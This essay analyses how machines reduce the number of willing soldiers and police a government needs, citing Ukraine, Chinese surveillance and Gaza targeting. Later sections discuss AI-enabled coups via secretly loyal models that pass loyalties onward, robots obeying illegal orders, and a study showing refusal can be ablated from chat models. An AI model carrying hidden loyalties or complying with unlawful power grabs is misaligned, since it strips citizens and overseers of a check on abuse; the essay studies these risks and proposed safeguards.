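Suppose a government can punish at most 500 soldiers. If 500 refuse an order, all of them can expect punishment, but if 50,000 refuse, each faces a 1 per cent chance. A soldier who wants to refuse therefore has to guess how many others will, and the others are making the same guess. Obeying also becomes more dangerous as more soldiers refuse, because the next government may prosecute those who fired.

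An army can obey for years while most of its members dislike their orders, then collapse once a few visible refusals change what its members expect each other to do. Assad's army survived tens of thousands of desertions after 2011. It fell apart in less than two weeks in late 2024, when rebels advanced and Assad's allies did little to stop them.

Commanders try to avoid orders that might split their forces, so many refusals happen before anyone gives an order. During Chile's 2019 protests, the president implied that he would order the army to repress the protesters. Military leaders sought to clarify his statements themselves, and so set the terms for what the army would and would not do. In Tunisia in 2011, the army was willing only to protect infrastructure and carry out its constitutional duties. Neither army appears to have openly defied an express presidential order to use force. Soldiers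 may therefore have more leverage than a count of open refusals would suggest. But soldiers' expectations of one another can also help a ruler, if he convinces each soldier that the rest will obey.

### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, a government needs 10,000 people who will fire on a crowd to put down a protest. Its security force has 100,000 members, but only 8 per cent of them, or 8,000, would fire, so the order fails.

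If drones, cameras and software let 7,500 people do the work of 10,000, the same 8,000 who are willing to obey are now enough, and the order succeeds. Nobody has become more willing to shoot. The government may still employ all 100,000 people, but it can carry out this order even if the other 92,000 refuse.

Call the amount by which machines multiply each person's output the multiplier. In the example it is 10,000 ÷ 7,500, or about 1.33. Refusal protects citizens only while

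share willing × size of force < people needed ÷ output multiplier from machines.

Here the left side is 8,000, and the right side falls to 8,000 when the multiplier reaches 1.25. Beyond that point the government has more willing people than it needs. The multiplier would have to reach 10 if only 1 per cent of the force were willing, and 100 if only 0.1 per cent were.

Even without machines, an order that needs 10,000 people from a force of 100,000 fails only if more than 90,000 refuse. A large force protects citizens less than it might seem to, because its size also makes it easier to find 10,000 people who will obey.

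The calculation's most important simplification is its assumption that the ruler can identify the willing and send only them. If he had to choose people at random and the multiplier were 10, he would have to send about 12,500 people to get the 1,000 willing ones he needed. About 11,500 armed people would then refuse in front of the crowd, and others could follow their example. Surveillance of his own forces would help him avoid this, as would the older method of keeping a few trusted units.

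It also treats willingness to obey as fixed, although people's willingness depends on what others do, and it assumes that those who refuse merely stand aside. If they defended the crowd, the government would need far more people. It would also need more people for larger protests, and machines need technicians, who may also refuse. But some people who would not shoot a protester at close range might agree to operate a camera or approve a drone's route, so machines could increase the share of people willing to obey as well as reduce the number needed.

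### Human staff did not stop Stalin or Mao

Stalin's secret police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, while he was also purging the secret police. Under Mao, officials kept taking grain from villages during a famine that killed tens of millions. Humans staffed both states at every level, and both men ruled until they died. The share of people willing to carry out orders was high because of terror, belief and ambition. Rulers have managed this without machines, though machines could make such a regime easier to build or harder to remove.

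A leader who already controls the government may also never need to give an order that soldiers would refuse. He can take power in steps that are each legal or arguably legal, such as replacing a commander or extending a state of emergency, and these steps succeed if most officials do nothing. An official who resists one of them risks their career or worse, without knowing whether colleagues think the step is wrong. By the time the leader needs open force, the people who might have organised a refusal may have lost their posts.

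### Leverage for soldiers, or for citizens?

Soldiers who can bring down a government can also replace it. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, an elite that builds a strong army to repress the poor may lose power to that army. They contrast Guatemala and El Salvador, where armies created by elites for repression later set up their own dictatorships, with Costa Rica, which had no army left to seize power. Oil money can buy soldiers' loyalty, but it also gives them more to seize, as would the profits of an automated economy.

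A new democracy still risks a coup, because soldiers expect it to cut the army's privileges as soon as it safely can, and its leaders cannot convincingly promise otherwise. A foreign threat lowers this risk, because the democracy then needs its army and has a reason to keep paying it. By the same reasoning, a democracy that planned to replace its soldiers with machines would have little to offer them, and they might stage a coup while they still could.

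A defection that helps protesters win can still cause trouble later. Ashley, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, studied nonviolent revolutions between 1945 and 2013. Those in which security forces defected were more likely to lead to coups and civil wars, and produced less democratic governments. Egypt followed this course. By February 2013, according to openDemocracy, some senior officers were privately asking liberal opposition groups whether they would approve of the army removing Mohamed Morsi, the elected president. The army removed him in July, with considerable popular support. In August, soldiers and police killed hundreds of his supporters in Cairo in a single day.

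## How far can machines replace soldiers and police?

Soldiers and police can protect citizens by refusing an order only while the government lacks enough other people willing to carry it out, and machines reduce the number it needs. The best evidence of how far machines have reduced that number comes from Ukraine, where both armies have spent years trying to replace soldiers with drones.

### Drones and soldiers in Ukraine

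By early 2025 Ukrainian officials attributed about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides to drones. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. But 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached their targets, and drones worked best alongside artillery.

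Ground robots have carried out a few operations without infantry. In December 2024 a Ukrainian National Guard brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only aerial drones and ground robots. In July 2025 another brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. A Ukrainian unit later said a robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days, though soldiers had to reload and service it every couple of days. These are the units' own accounts, and people steered the robots remotely.

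Few of these machines are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. A pilot usually flies the drone over a video link and picks the target. On some models, once the pilot has locked on to it, software can steer the drone for the last few hundred metres even if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A crew would then get roughly five times as many hits from the same number of drones.

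Drones need people to operate and support them. A pilot often works with a navigator and someone who prepares the explosives, while others repair the drones, drive supplies forward and hold the trenches. Ukraine had one of the world's most experienced drone forces but was still badly short of soldiers. President Volodymyr Zelensky put the country's forces at 880,000 in January 2025. A year later the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for about two million people who had avoided mobilisation.

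That supports the objection for wars between armies. But protesters rarely jam radio signals or shell repair workshops, so machines that a government used against its own citizens would last longer and need fewer people to maintain them.

Machines may replace soldiers in staff jobs faster than in combat. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps find targets. With it, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison covers only one kind of desk job.

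### Police work

Machines have taken over much less of policing. Since 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls, and the drones often arrive before officers do. Many other American forces have copied the practice, but a drone that films a suspect still cannot make an arrest. New York's police tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, with officers accompanying it, and withdrew it after a few months. In 2016, Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers, but they controlled the robot remotely and a human decided to set off the bomb.

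Surveillance is further along, and it can reduce the need for force by preventing protests. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested this in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined records of almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020. Local governments bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras after unrest in their area.

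The study tested whether the purchases worked by using the weather, which affects how much people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere. The companies also gained, producing about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning a government contract.

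This is good but indirect evidence that surveillance suppresses protest. Places that buy a lot of facial recognition may also police more heavily in other ways, and Chinese censorship affects which protests reach the news. If the finding is right, it matters for the objection because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd only if one has gathered.

However, China still needs police alongside its cameras. In Xinjiang, where it built one of the world's most intrusive surveillance systems, the regional government advertised roughly 100,000 police and security jobs in about a year from the summer of 2016. It needed people to staff checkpoints, visit homes and detain those the software flagged. UN investigators reported in 2025 that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to catch women who broke the compulsory hijab law, but the government still relied on armed men to crush the protests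 of January 2026.

### Obeying what the software shows

Even where soldiers and police keep their jobs, AI can make them worse at judging orders. A soldier facing a crowd can see whether people are armed, but an officer who sees only a map of marked threats has to trust whoever built the map.

Yuval Abraham described an extreme version in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly checking that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database that helps analysts cross-check information.

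If the officers' account is accurate, humans approved each strike but had little chance to refuse one for a good reason. A government that controlled such a system could use the same method at home, labelling protesters as armed rebels before any soldier saw them. Independent AI advice might help soldiers recognise unlawful orders, but only if their commanders let them use it.

### Can robots hold hostile territory?

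A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* makes the strongest case that machines are not enough. The commenter argues that a victor must still govern after destroying an army, and that a modern economy produces little for a government whose people won't cooperate. In the commenter's view, the only method that works is to fill the territory with riflemen and police while persuading people to accept the government, and robots persuade no better than bombs do. A government can face the same problem at home when its people protest. The commenter put the chance of a government losing such a struggle at 5 to 20 per cent, but gave no source.

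Holding a country can take a very large force. In 1995 James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, noted that Britain had used about 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At that rate, a country of 40 million people would require 800,000. This ratio is only a rough guide, because when Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, compared 171 campaigns against insurgents in a 2011 study, he found no reliable threshold for success.

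Another commenter replied that a state with automated production would not need a willing population, only control of the mines and other resources from which robots make more robots. Angola's civil war, which ended in 2002, is a partial precedent. The government lost control of millions of people and much of the countryside to rebels, but it kept the capital and its income from offshore oil.

Mines on land are harder to protect. In Nigeria, attacks on pipelines and oil workers in the Niger Delta cut output by roughly a quarter in the late 2000s. In 2009 the government offered the fighters an amnesty, and it later paid monthly stipends to about 30,000 people. This supports the first commenter's view that no number of robots could secure mines against a truly hostile population. But the stipends went to armed men, and most people in the Delta stayed poor.

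As the one exception, the commenter said a government could hold the mines if it were willing to kill or expel the people living around them. A third participant identified this as the assumption on which the disagreement depends. States have often been willing to do this. In September 2023 more than 100,000 ethnic Armenians, almost the whole population, fled Nagorno-Karabakh within days of an Azerbaijani offensive. Azerbaijan denied expelling them, but with them gone it did not have to win them over or garrison their towns.

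Mass killing and expulsion have so far required many human participants, some of whom might refuse. If machines replace them, one reason to think this exception to the occupation argument unlikely disappears. The argument is weakest when a government wants only the land. It is still good when a government wants taxpayers, workers or a quiet country, and it probably holds for the robots of the next few years.

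Other commenters doubted that occupation matters so much in war, because a state may be content to destroy its enemy's factories and air defences and then leave. That may be true of wars between states, but a government cannot leave its own country, so the objection does little to weaken the argument about protest.

### Forces loyal to one person

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A small automated force might therefore be enough to overthrow a government that still employs hundreds of thousands of human soldiers.

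They argue that AI systems could be designed to be loyal to one leader, and would replace civil servants and workers who might strike, as well as soldiers. Once in power, the leader could also replace the allies who helped with the coup. The systems might also be secretly loyal to someone else. For example, a company's chief executive could order its AI to make the next generation of systems loyal to the executive, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to later systems, one of which an army might buy.

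Governments have reasons to avoid such weapons, since hidden loyalties in a model are harder to detect than faults in a tank. Forethought expects armies to be cautious but thinks competition could override this. In one of its scenarios, rising tension with a rival leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, others insist that they obey the law, and the developers train them to do both without settling which takes priority. Nobody in the government needs to be planning a coup at that point, but the ambiguity becomes dangerous later, when a leader gives an illegal order and some of the robots comply.

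The scenario depends on AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, including robots that can fully replace infantry. Ukraine's remotely operated machines are a long way from that. But the incentive to automate is already visible there, because a country short of soldiers has a strong reason to automate whatever it can, and its enemy has the same reason.

### What could replace human refusal?

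One option is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They warned that AI agents without such limits could become perfect henchmen. A machine has no family or career to protect, so it could refuse orders that a frightened conscript would obey.

Each soldier decides whether to refuse an order partly by guessing what the others will do, while copies of the same model are likely to all make the same decision. That solves the problem of coordinating a refusal, but it also means that one flaw in training, or one deliberate change, could make the whole force obey. Even law-abiding machines might not stop a leader who takes power in arguably legal steps.

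Another option is to divide control. The essay *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that robot armies would make revolts pointless because they would never hesitate to shoot. It suggests giving everyone a piece of a cryptographic key, so that the AI would carry out an order only if enough people contributed their pieces. If an order needs k of n holders, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. With 1,000 holders and a threshold of 901, any 100 can stop an order, but no one can do so alone.

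On paper this is a much stronger check than the human force in the earlier example, because only 10 per cent have to refuse, not more than 90 per cent. But an army under attack cannot wait for 901 signatures, so it would want exceptions, which a leader could try to use at home. The essay does not specify how to set the threshold, and it predicts that the scheme would work only within a single country. Forethought's less ambitious proposal is that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

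Formal checks such as courts, legislatures and chains of command might also grow stronger, because reliable machines would follow their rules, while human officials can quietly ignore a court ruling or a minister's instruction. A democracy that wrote good rules might then be more stable than one that depends on its soldiers' consciences. But those consciences are also a safeguard when the rules are bad. One administration could automate the army carelessly and leave the flawed system to its successor. Police would also find it harder to uncover a plot that needed hardly any recruits, since few people could reveal it.

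Whoever controls the systems may be able to change any of these safeguards. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed how easy this can be. In each of 13 openly available chat models, the researchers found a single pattern of internal activity that largely determined whether the model refused a request. When they suppressed that pattern, which no general can do to a soldier, the models complied with harmful requests and lost little of their other ability.

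Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but thinks one person would struggle to remove others, such as legislative oversight or contract terms that the technology itself enforces. That seems right as long as the people who maintain the systems do not all answer to the leader.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company could refuse a government. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the court's opinion. Machines would have to do roughly these two jobs to replace soldiers and police.

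In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government may respond this way. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a designation under a different law. In Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered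 necessary and authorised by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Katsas's reasoning is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI will refuse bad orders. A supplier that can make a model refuse can also withhold something the state needs, and the state may treat that ability as a security risk. It has some reason to, since voters did not choose Anthropic's executives and few people would want a company to be able to switch off an army in wartime. But if a government removes every supplier able to refuse, it also loses a check on itself.

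Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

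Even if Anthropic won in court, it would have limited leverage, because the Pentagon can buy from other companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A company's refusal, like a soldier's, matters much more if others refuse too.

Employees of AI companies also have some leverage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google workers signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google let the contract lapse. But in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Forethought expects AI companies to automate their own engineering too, which would leave fewer employees who could object.
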